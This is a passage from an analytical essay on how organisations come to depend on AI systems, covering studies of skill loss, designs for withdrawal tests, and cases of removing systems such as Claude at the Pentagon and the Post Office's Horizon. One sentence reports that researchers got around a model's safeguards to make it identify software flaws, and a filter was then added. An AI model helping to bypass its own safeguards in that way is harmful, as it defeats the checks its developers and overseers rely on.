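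Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the protective version. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the protective version did about as well as that group. Many of the pupils with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for solutions and copied them. Bastani and colleagues report that these pupils did not notice that they had learned less, so asking people whether they could manage without AI is a poor substitute for testing them. Because the exam followed directly after the practice, the trial cannot show whether the pupils later caught up.

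The same thing can happen to adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

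Quiz scores varied widely among the programmers with AI. Seven who asked the assistant only to explain concepts averaged 65%, while four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

Other research has found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored a modest 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and they kept this gain a week later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies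 afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. Whether newcomers learn therefore seems to depend a good deal on what they use the AI for. Employers should worry most about trainees who submit finished work that the AI produced, because their output may look the best.

Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, which found that management consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but could not do them once the AI was gone. The consultants had not lost the skill, because they never had it, but a manager who saw only their finished work could not have known that they lacked it.

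### Sudden loss of access

Some experiments remove the AI within minutes, and it is easy to read too much into their results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. One group had a chatbot that already had the answers, and lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, that group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had the chatbot.

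Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to make sure that participants could handle basic fractions. But people in the chatbot group who couldn't do fractions passed this check because the chatbot solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the chatbot, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). Much of the first result may therefore have come from not testing people beforehand.

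The smaller gap is probably real, but adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so lost skill does not explain it. The chatbot group had practised less on the earlier problems and may also have been less willing to try. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, but in the second the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. An organisation that tests its staff in their first hour without AI will pick up the same annoyance and reluctance, so it should test them again once they are used to working without it.

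*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer interruption, in which ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, gave up chatbots for four working days and kept diaries. They put off tasks until the chatbot came back, or dropped them altogether. They accepted lower standards in their writing and often underestimated how long a job would take. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had come to think of as a burden on others, and two found it more useful than the chatbot. The study did not measure how much work anyone completed, but the diaries show that counting finished tasks would miss much of the damage, since a person can keep up the count for four days by postponing everything difficult.

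Italy provided a larger test in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the effect on programmers who share code on GitHub. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users were less likely to publish new versions of their software in the first two business days of the ban, but quickly recovered. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began and found no significant change in overall output, though less experienced programmers improved.

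*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found a different result. It compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. It estimated that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, and found that ChatGPT made the most difference to less experienced programmers' productivity. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to study, because programmers plan, write and test software in cycles.

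Neither team measured lost skill. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so few programmers had had time to forget much, and the 6.4% is better read as the tool's contribution, like the caseworker's 20 claims a day. Programmers also had ChatGPT back in the four weeks after the ban that Bonabi and colleagues studied, so those weeks do not show how well they would have learned to work without it. Today's assistants do far more of programmers' work than ChatGPT did in 2023, so losing them would probably do more harm.

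The figures for the chatbot outages of 2025 and 2026 are cruder. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives about 68,000 user reports of trouble with ChatGPT on 2 December 2025, and 314,996 with Claude in the first three months of 2026. These totals show that many people noticed the outages, but they don't measure how much work went undone, because someone who reported a problem and then finished the job by hand counts the same as someone who stopped working. An organisation with its own records could get a better estimate by comparing its output during an outage with its output in the same hours of other weeks, and then checking whether staff caught up on the delayed work or dropped it.

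### Which skills fade

Aviation has been automated for longer, and research on pilots gives a more precise idea of which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to keep these abilities better.

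The researchers had no test results for the same pilots from before they came to rely on automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. Concern about such skills has still influenced policy. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator has recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot.

If caseworkers are like pilots, they will still know how to work through a claim form long after they have stopped noticing that a payslip contradicts it. A test of routine claims would then overestimate how well they work without the AI. It would also fail to measure whether they can spot the AI's errors, the most important ability while the AI is still running. The programmers were also weak at finding errors, which fits this pattern, although they were learning something new and the pilots were not.

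### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some skills can disappear without much harm. One participant in the South Korean diary study, a graduate student in computer science, said that as a researcher rather than a developer they would never need to write code entirely unaided, and saw no reason to learn how. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily look up syntax, and they expect knowing syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

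This is a good argument if the AI stays available and someone or something can still catch its errors. Caseworkers who forget how to calculate a payment by hand have lost very little, because a spreadsheet can do the sum and check the AI's answer. Losing the ability to judge whether a claimant really lives alone is more serious, because no spreadsheet can check that judgment and the agency may learn of a mistake only if the claimant appeals. Availability also matters more to some users than to others. The student can wait even a month for a chatbot to come back, but claimants can't go that long without money.

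A fallback only has to meet the minimum the agency set in advance, not match the AI, so the agency can let unaided performance decline as long as staff could still meet that minimum. A drop from 10 claims a day per caseworker to 6 may be harmless in an office with plenty of caseworkers, but an office with 100 would process about 12,000 claims a month instead of the 20,000 the agency would expect from their old pace.

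### Running a withdrawal test

The best time to take the first measurement is before the AI is introduced. An agency that did not do so can use old records of speed and accuracy, or test caseworkers at a neighbouring agency that has not automated. Both are worse options because the claims and the rules may have changed.

The agency should then pick staff at random, including newcomers, rather than choose the people who now produce the most. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI, then alone again. Forecasts of performance in the last stage based on the middle stage were 0.22 correct answers a minute too high for those who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for those who had not.

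The test conditions should differ only in whether people can use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it. The gap is weak evidence of AI's effect because the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. The benefits agency could draw all its test claims from the same month, include both routine and difficult cases, and have a specialist decide the correct answers beforehand.

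Staff may also cheat, often without meaning any harm. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An agency can block AI tools on its own network, but staff may still use them on their phones. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, to get people to follow the rules.

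Short tests can mislead because people can postpone hard work for a few days, as the South Korean diaries showed. The agency could therefore give many caseworkers a one-day test and have a smaller team work without AI for three months. During the first weeks, the AI could continue to decide the team's claims while the agency compares the team's decisions with the AI's, so that no claimant suffers from the test. Later the team's own decisions should take effect, since people work differently when the result counts. The agency should record how many claims the team decides, gets wrong and puts aside, and how much overtime and help it needs.

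If caseworkers used to get 10% of decisions wrong and now get 15% wrong, the agency needs about 700 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some caseworkers are much better than others. A team of ten could decide 700 claims in two to three weeks. A trial of 50 claims would probably miss the change, and managers might take that as proof that nothing was wrong.

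The table gives some possible results, as correct decisions per caseworker per day.

| Before the AI | With the AI | First week without it | Third month without it | What the agency has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | It would lose a tool but no skill, and would mainly need more staff. |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 10 | Skill had faded, but practice brought it back. |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 6 | Practice alone has not helped, so staff may need teaching. |
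| No record | 30 | 2 | 3 | These are probably newcomers who never learned the task. |

The agency should worry about the last two rows and about any result that leaves the whole office below its minimum. An average can also hide problems. If three veterans do most of the team's work, the agency will lose its ability to manage without AI when they retire.

It should also check the caseworkers' performance with the AI switched on, by slipping some wrong recommendations into a set of test claims and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, they are not supervising the system effectively, even if they can decide claims quickly without it.

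If managers object that they cannot spare even ten people from AI-assisted work for three months, and they are right, the agency already depends on the system more heavily than its plans assume. It should find out why before it hands over more of the work.

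## Estimating the time and cost of withdrawal from past cases

A test with ten caseworkers can show the benefits agency how well people work without the AI system, but not how long removing the system from the whole organisation would take. Planners who estimate this time from their own list of steps usually guess too low, because they do not foresee the lawsuits, slow approvals and reluctant colleagues. Reference class forecasting, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed for transport projects, starts from how long similar projects took and then adjusts for how the new one differs.

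Few organisations have removed an AI system that they relied on, so planners also have to learn from cases involving older computer systems. They have to read dates carefully, because news reports usually give the day when an organisation stopped using the old system. Withdrawal time runs until the organisation does the task acceptably again, which can be much later.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

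On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early March. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

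Claude had become part of the military's work in less than a year. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks. According to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, the military relied on AI tools to help target weapons, plan operations and analyse information, and many of its programmers wrote software with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many instructions and automated workflows built with Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software.

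People in the industry doubted that six months would be enough. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

After the order, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A Pentagon technologist said others were deliberately delaying, or "slow-rolling", the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving fully to a rival and keeping a quick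 way back.

Such delays make it hard to use the case as a measure of technical difficulty, because some of the time went on engineering and some on waiting to see whether the order would last. It was reasonable to hope for a reprieve, since the courts were divided. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the wider blacklisting, though *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using the product. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a supply-chain designation by two votes to one (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

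Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that the move from Anthropic's models to others was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, takes the figure to refer to the military's classified systems, but Michael did not explain whether it counted systems, users or volume of work. A South Korean news article, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

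The removal therefore took a little over seven months, against a plan of six. 정 puts the delay at about two months, although the BBC's report came only five weeks after the planned finish at the end of August. Either way, the Pentagon finished well before the 12 months at the low end of Saunders's range. Preparation may have helped, since the Pentagon's chief AI officer said soon after the designation that engineers were already working to install alternative models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. Saunders may also have been describing one system going through the ordinary process, which an agency under presidential orders could speed up.

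It is less clear when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". According to 정, the BBC attributed the late finish to the number of systems that contained Claude, and 정 names Maven as one of the places where the military used it. Michael's statement is hard to believe if Maven was among the systems that caused the delay, but both accounts could be true if only other systems caused it. Michael was also defending a policy that was still before the courts, and so had a reason to describe the move as smooth. Logs showing when a Maven user last received an answer from Claude would settle the question.

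Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote on 26 October that it was "far from clear" the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology. However, the reports they cite on the military's struggle to remove Claude date from March, which makes them weak evidence about October.

Published accounts give no figure for the Pentagon's costs, which would include rebuilt software, new certifications and slower work in the meantime. During a lawsuit, Anthropic claimed that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A planner should not count that loss to the supplier as part of the customer's withdrawal cost.

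Accounts of the replacements conflict too. In March a contractor complained that Grok, the model made by xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both could be right, because models change a great deal in six months. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the restrictions of the military's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. This compares home with office, so it doesn't show how much worse the work became after Claude was withdrawn.

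The Pentagon reversed its dependence on one supplier. Michael called it a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, and the department now uses several. But its functional dependence appears to be as strong as before. One official described refusing to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The return to Excel shows that people could still do some tasks without AI, but the reports do not describe a test of whether the military could do without it altogether.

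Google's earlier withdrawal from the same programme had a similar result. Google was the original partner in Project Maven and left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the contract, and the work continued. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir now owns the Maven platform, which also holds the data the models work on. Replacing Claude within that platform did not reduce the military's dependence on Palantir.

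### A model withdrawn after three days

The Pentagon had six months' notice, but customers of two newer Anthropic models had almost none in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it disabled both for everyone the same day. The order did not cover its other models, including the older Opus 4.8.

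The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

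The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. Opus 4.8 now answered some of these requests for Fable's users. Many of the partners Anthropic had chosen for Mythos 5, including those abroad, were still waiting for access.

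The recorded losses are mostly lost opportunities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt would cut this work short. More than a hundred executives complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Because the letter was an appeal to lift the order, it described the harm in the strongest terms, but neither it nor the other reports counted unrepaired flaws, lost money or interrupted services. The number of organisations affected is also uncertain. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* says around 50 had access to Mythos 5, while Bloomberg Government says Anthropic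 had opened Mythos to more than 150 that month.

Customers coped, but this is weak evidence of how hard it is to withdraw a model. Three days is too short to dismiss a workforce, lose a skill or rewrite a law. The tools people had used the week before were still running, and staff still knew how to use them. Some security teams had worked with an earlier version of Mythos for longer, but the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The same cut-off two years later, after customers had rebuilt their work around Fable, would have been a much harder test of their dependence.

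The episode is better evidence of how little warning an organisation may get. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since told potential investors that government actions could disrupt its business. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security company Black Duck said security leaders were now wary of relying on models that could disappear from the market.

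Other governments took the cut-off as a reason to develop their own models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries that were already putting public money into about 135 such projects. If the projects succeed, these countries will depend less on American suppliers, though not necessarily less on AI.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

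Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, has been much harder to remove than either of these. It is not AI, but it shows how long a system can stay in use after almost everyone wants it gone. The Post Office began installing it in 1999, and Fujitsu has run it since. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

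In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make branch accounts show false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter the accounts remotely. The judge considered the version in use since 2017 much more robust than earlier ones. This helps explain why the Post Office kept using Horizon after the judgment, but not why replacing it has taken so long.

The Post Office announced in 2021 that it would build a successor to Horizon, and planned to finish around 2025, when its contract with Fujitsu was due to end. The original budget was about £180 million. By 2024 the estimate had risen to about £1.1 billion, and completion had slipped to as late as 2030. The Post Office then gave up building its own system and set out to buy one. At the end of 2025 it was still using Horizon and had extended the Fujitsu contract to keep the system running.

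£1.1 billion comes to about £95,000 for each of roughly 11,500 branches, a high price for a system that mainly records counter transactions. Replacement is difficult because every branch uses Horizon for nearly everything it sells, from stamps to bank deposits, and the system exchanges data with the banks and companies whose services the branches offer. The Post Office can't close for a year while engineers work on a successor. Replacing the software will not restore what the sub-postmasters lost. By the time Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, many of those convicted had gone bankrupt or been imprisoned, and some had died.

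Planners should treat Horizon as a warning about systems whose replacements do not exist yet. The Post Office set out to write a new system and had to keep Horizon until the new one worked, whereas the Pentagon could buy finished models from companies eager to sell.

### Dutch voting machines

The Netherlands abandoned voting machines, which nearly all of its municipalities used, and went back to paper ballots. In October 2006 a group of campaigners showed on television that they could quickly change the chips in the country's most common voting machine so that it miscounted votes. Tests also found that radio signals from some machines could reveal how a person was voting. At the end of that month, about three weeks before a parliamentary election, the government withdrew approval of one manufacturer's machines, so Amsterdam, which had used them, voted with paper and pencil.

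In autumn 2007, after an official commission criticised how the government approved and supervised voting machines, the government withdrew the rules under which it had approved the remaining ones. In May 2008 it decided to return to paper for good, and the whole country voted on paper in the European election of June 2009.

That election came about 20 months after the old approvals ended, but most of the delay was due to the electoral calendar. Amsterdam's three weeks are closer to the time the change itself required. Officials there knew how to run a paper election because the city had adopted the machines only recently. Dutch law still provided for paper ballots, and polling staff needed little training to hand them out and count them.

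Municipalities had to write off machines they had paid for and find people to count votes by hand. They also gave up the quick results that had made the machines attractive. The government decided to accept a slower count, which shortened the withdrawal as much as any preparation did. Getting an election result a few hours late harms few people, but a benefits agency has less freedom to accept delays because claimants who wait months for a payment can lose their homes.

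### Cancelled public algorithms

A longer list of withdrawals comes from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They included tools for detecting benefit fraud, assessing children's risk of abuse and predicting crime. Common reasons for ending a system included doubts about whether it worked, lawsuits, press investigations and criticism from civil society groups.

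The list shows that governments do stop using algorithms, sometimes on a large scale. The researchers wanted to learn why public bodies had cancelled them and did not set out to measure how long cancellation took, so planners cannot use their work to calculate an average withdrawal time. A pause is also different from a withdrawal. An agency may stop a pilot project without affecting its service, because its staff had never stopped doing the work.

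A British case shows how quickly a government can withdraw an algorithm under those conditions. From 2015 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised the red group more closely. Campaigners challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. In early August 2020, the Home Office said it would stop using the tool, and it did so within the week. Officials had still decided every application themselves, so the department had to replace only the sorting. Withdrawing the tool did not in itself reverse the refusals it had influenced.

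### Why some withdrawals were quick

In all the quickest withdrawals, an alternative was already working. Fable's users had Opus 4.8, Amsterdam had paper ballots, and the Home Office had officials who still decided visa applications. The alternative only has to meet the organisation's minimum requirements, but somebody has to be able to use it immediately.

The difficulty of withdrawing a system seems to depend less on how long it has been in use than on how many other things people have built on top of it. Some Dutch municipalities had used voting machines for decades and still managed without them. A polling station can replace a voting machine without rewriting anything else. Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks for a much shorter time, but its users had connected it to databases, software and one another's work, and removing it took seven months.

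Authority also helped. Hegseth could order a change across the whole department and put the career of anyone who refused at risk. His order also reached contractors. Within days of the ban, an investor told the broadcaster CNBC that ten defence start-ups in its portfolio were already replacing Claude for military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Start-ups may find it easier to change software than the Pentagon does, and these ones stood to lose their main customer. But authority alone can't create an alternative. Since 2019 the Post Office has had strong reasons to replace Horizon, along with the government's backing, but both have had to wait for replacement software.

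The size of the change also matters. Replacing one language model with another leaves staff, budgets and procedures largely unchanged. The benefits agency would have to return work to humans after letting most of its skilled staff go and relying on an AI system for years. None of the cases here involves that kind of withdrawal, so the quick ones are little help in estimating how long it would take.

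### Which cases get recorded

Even a much larger collection of cases could mislead, because researchers and reporters do not see a fair sample of withdrawals. A study of cancelled systems leaves out any agency that considered leaving, found that it could not and kept its system, so the study's estimate is too optimistic.

Suppose 100 organisations decide to remove an AI system. Forty finish within six months, 30 take two years, and 30 give up and are still using it five years later. A researcher who collects only completed withdrawals will find that 40 of the 70, or 57%, took no more than six months. But an organisation that has just decided to leave has a 40% chance of finishing that quickly and a 30% chance of not leaving at all, which the researcher cannot estimate from completed withdrawals alone.

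News coverage tends to bias estimates in the opposite direction, because a smooth change of supplier gets far less attention than a months-long fight between the Pentagon and an AI company. If reporters cover one in ten of the 40 quick withdrawals and half of the other 60 attempts, only 4 of the 34 cases they cover will be quick ones. A planner who relied on the press would put the chance of finishing within six months at about 12%.

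The two distortions do not reliably cancel out. The Data Justice Lab's list is affected mainly by the first. The Pentagon and Horizon cases are prominent because of the second. The dispute that made the Pentagon case famous also changed how long the withdrawal took, because it gave staff a reason to wait while leaders had a reason to hurry.

A fairer study would follow every attempt to leave a system from the decision onward, including attempts that failed. A government could list all the AI systems whose contracts came up for renewal in one year, ask which ones the agencies had wanted to replace, and check again each year. Unfinished removals should stay in the calculation with the time they have taken so far. Horizon, for example, counts as "more than four years" if measured from 2021. Leaving it out because its final figure is unknown would remove the slowest case from the data. Until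 such a study exists, the benefits agency can ask neighbouring agencies about every system they have tried to remove, especially the attempts they abandoned.

### Making an estimate for one organisation

The agency should make separate estimates for changing supplier and for returning the work to people. If it expects engineers to need four months to adapt its software to a rival model, and approval to take another six, its own estimate for changing supplier is ten months.

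The Pentagon is the closest comparison, but the correction it suggests depends on which forecast of its removal the agency uses. The removal took about a fifth longer than Hegseth's six-month deadline, which would turn the agency's ten months into 12. But it took only 40% to 60% of the time Saunders thought recertification alone might need, which would turn ten months into four to six. Hegseth's figure was an order and Saunders's was a contractor's general estimate, and neither was a worked-out plan like the agency's. Because one case is not enough to set the size of the correction, the agency would do better to compare how long its own last few software replacements took with what it had planned. The Pentagon case can still serve as a check. If a small agency without emergency powers expects to finish in two months, it should explain why it will be so much faster.

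Returning the work to people takes longer. Suppose the agency has 100 caseworkers left and needs six months to get a budget for 400 new posts, then three months to recruit the first group. As in the earlier example, each caseworker can train two recruits in six months. The agency would then have 300 caseworkers after 15 months and, if it recruits the second group while the first is training, 500 after 21. Horizon's replacement was planned to take about four years and was later forecast to take about nine. An overrun on that scale would turn 21 months into nearly four years. Horizon is an extreme case and a software project, so the agency need not expect such an overrun, but it should know what it would do if one happened.

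The consequences of withdrawal depend heavily on whether the AI can keep running while the agency hires caseworkers. If it can, the agency pays for both the system and a growing staff, but claimants still get decisions. If a court order or a supplier's failure stops the system on the first day, the 100 remaining caseworkers leave 80,000 claims undecided every month for 15 months. 300 caseworkers then leave 40,000 a month undecided for another six months. By the time the agency has its 500 caseworkers, 1.44 million claims are waiting, which is more than a year's work for all of them. The backlog would actually be larger, because caseworkers decide fewer claims while they are training others. And since 500 caseworkers can only keep up with new claims, the backlog would never shrink unless the agency hired more people or found a faster way to work.

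An estimate of withdrawal time also needs an estimate of how much notice users will get. The Pentagon's contractors had six months, while Fable's users lost access on the day of the order. The agency should work out its backlog for both cases.

The table lists the cases. "Actual time" is the time from the order or announcement until the organisation stopped using the system, unless otherwise noted.

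| Case | What was embedded | Who ordered removal | Planned time | Actual time | Cost | Replacement | Not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | A model in classified systems, including Maven | The president and the defence secretary | 6 months | Just over 7 months | Software rebuilding, recertification and slower work; total unknown | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Probably some of the agents and workflows that staff had built |
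| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Models released three days earlier | The US government, through export controls | Immediate | Same day; Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Lost security testing; total unknown | Opus 4.8 and other models, until access returned | Some harmless requests that the new filter blocks |
| Horizon at the UK Post Office | Transactions and accounts in about 11,500 branches | The Post Office | About 4 years, to 2025 | Unfinished at the end of 2025; forecast in 2024 to last until as late as 2030 | Estimate rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion | None yet at the end of 2025 | Livelihoods and years lost to wrongful convictions |
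| Dutch voting machines, 2006–2009 | Voting in nearly all municipalities | The national government | In time for the next election | About 3 weeks in Amsterdam; about 20 months until the first nationwide paper vote | Discarded machines and more counting staff | Paper ballots | Quick results |
| UK visa-sorting tool, 2020 | The sorting of applications, with officials still deciding | The Home Office, during a court challenge | Less than a week | Less than a week | Little retraining, since officials had stayed in post | Another way of sorting applications | Refusals that the tool had already influenced |

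## Deciding how far to commit before the risks are known

An estimate of withdrawal cost is most useful before an organisation adopts an AI system, when the estimate can still change the decision. The usual rule is to adopt the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. That rule can lead to the wrong decision when the organisation cannot undo its commitment and will know more later.

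### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people preserve the land, they can still develop it later, but once they develop it, they cannot get the wilderness back if they come to value it more. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to avoid the irreversible choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Option value is the worth of keeping the choice open until more is known.

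Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory either now or next year holds something like a financial option, a right to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should build now only if the expected profit is greater than the option's value.

Take the benefits agency before it automates, with all 500 caseworkers in post. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and compare each course with never adopting the AI. If the agency adopts the system for every claim now, it gains 10 in the first period. After that, the system is worth another 40 with probability 0.7, or turns out to be bad at unusual claims and loses 60 with probability 0.3. If the agency has no way out, adopting now is worth

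10 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) = 10 + 28 − 18 = 20

By the usual rule, the agency should go ahead. But suppose it could wait for one period and learn in the meantime whether the system is good, perhaps by watching a neighbouring agency. It would give up the first 10 and then adopt only a good system, which is worth

0.7 × 40 = 28

Waiting is better by 8, because it costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 18.

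An exit changes the comparison. If the agency could withdraw a bad system at a cost of c, adopting now would be worth

10 + 28 − 0.3c = 38 − 0.3c

This is more than 28, the value of waiting, as long as the full withdrawal cost c, estimated as in the previous section, is below about 33. At a cost of 20, adopting now is worth 32. At a cost of 50, it is worth only 23, so the agency would do better to wait. If it had already adopted a bad system at that cost, it would still be right to withdraw, since staying would lose 60. If the agency could bring the cost down from 50 to 20 by keeping more caseworkers, it could spend up to 4 on doing so and still do at least as well as by waiting.

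The size of the possible gain does not affect when the agency should adopt. If a good system were worth 80 instead of 40, adopting now with no exit would be worth 48 and waiting would be worth 56, so waiting would still be better by 8. The agency gets the later gain either way, so the only benefit of waiting is avoiding the loss. The economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. A supplier's claims about how good its system will become are therefore no reason to hurry, unless waiting would make the later gain smaller.

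The probabilities in the example are invented, and officials at a real agency would struggle to agree on theirs, but they may not need to agree exactly. With these payoffs and no exit, waiting is better whenever the chance of a bad system is above 10/60, or about 17%, even though the expected benefit of adopting now stays positive until that chance reaches 50%. An official who puts the chance at 25% and one who puts it at 45% should therefore both wait. A later section covers choices where people's estimates differ too much for them to agree on what to do.

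### When waiting teaches nothing

The agency's neighbours may be waiting too, or their claims may be too different to be informative. A year later, the agency would then face the same odds as before. It would adopt anyway, since the expected benefit is still positive, and waiting would be worth only

28 − 18 = 10

Adopting fully at once, worth 20, is now better than delaying, because delaying loses the first period's gain and brings no benefit in return.

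The agency could instead let the AI decide one claim in ten. Suppose that this pilot is enough to reveal whether the system is good. The agency gains a tenth of the first 10, which is 1. If the system is good, the agency extends it to all claims and gains the full 40. If it is bad, assume the worst, which is that the agency can never withdraw even the pilot and loses a tenth of 60, or 6. The pilot is worth

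1 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 6) = 1 + 28 − 1.8 = 27.2

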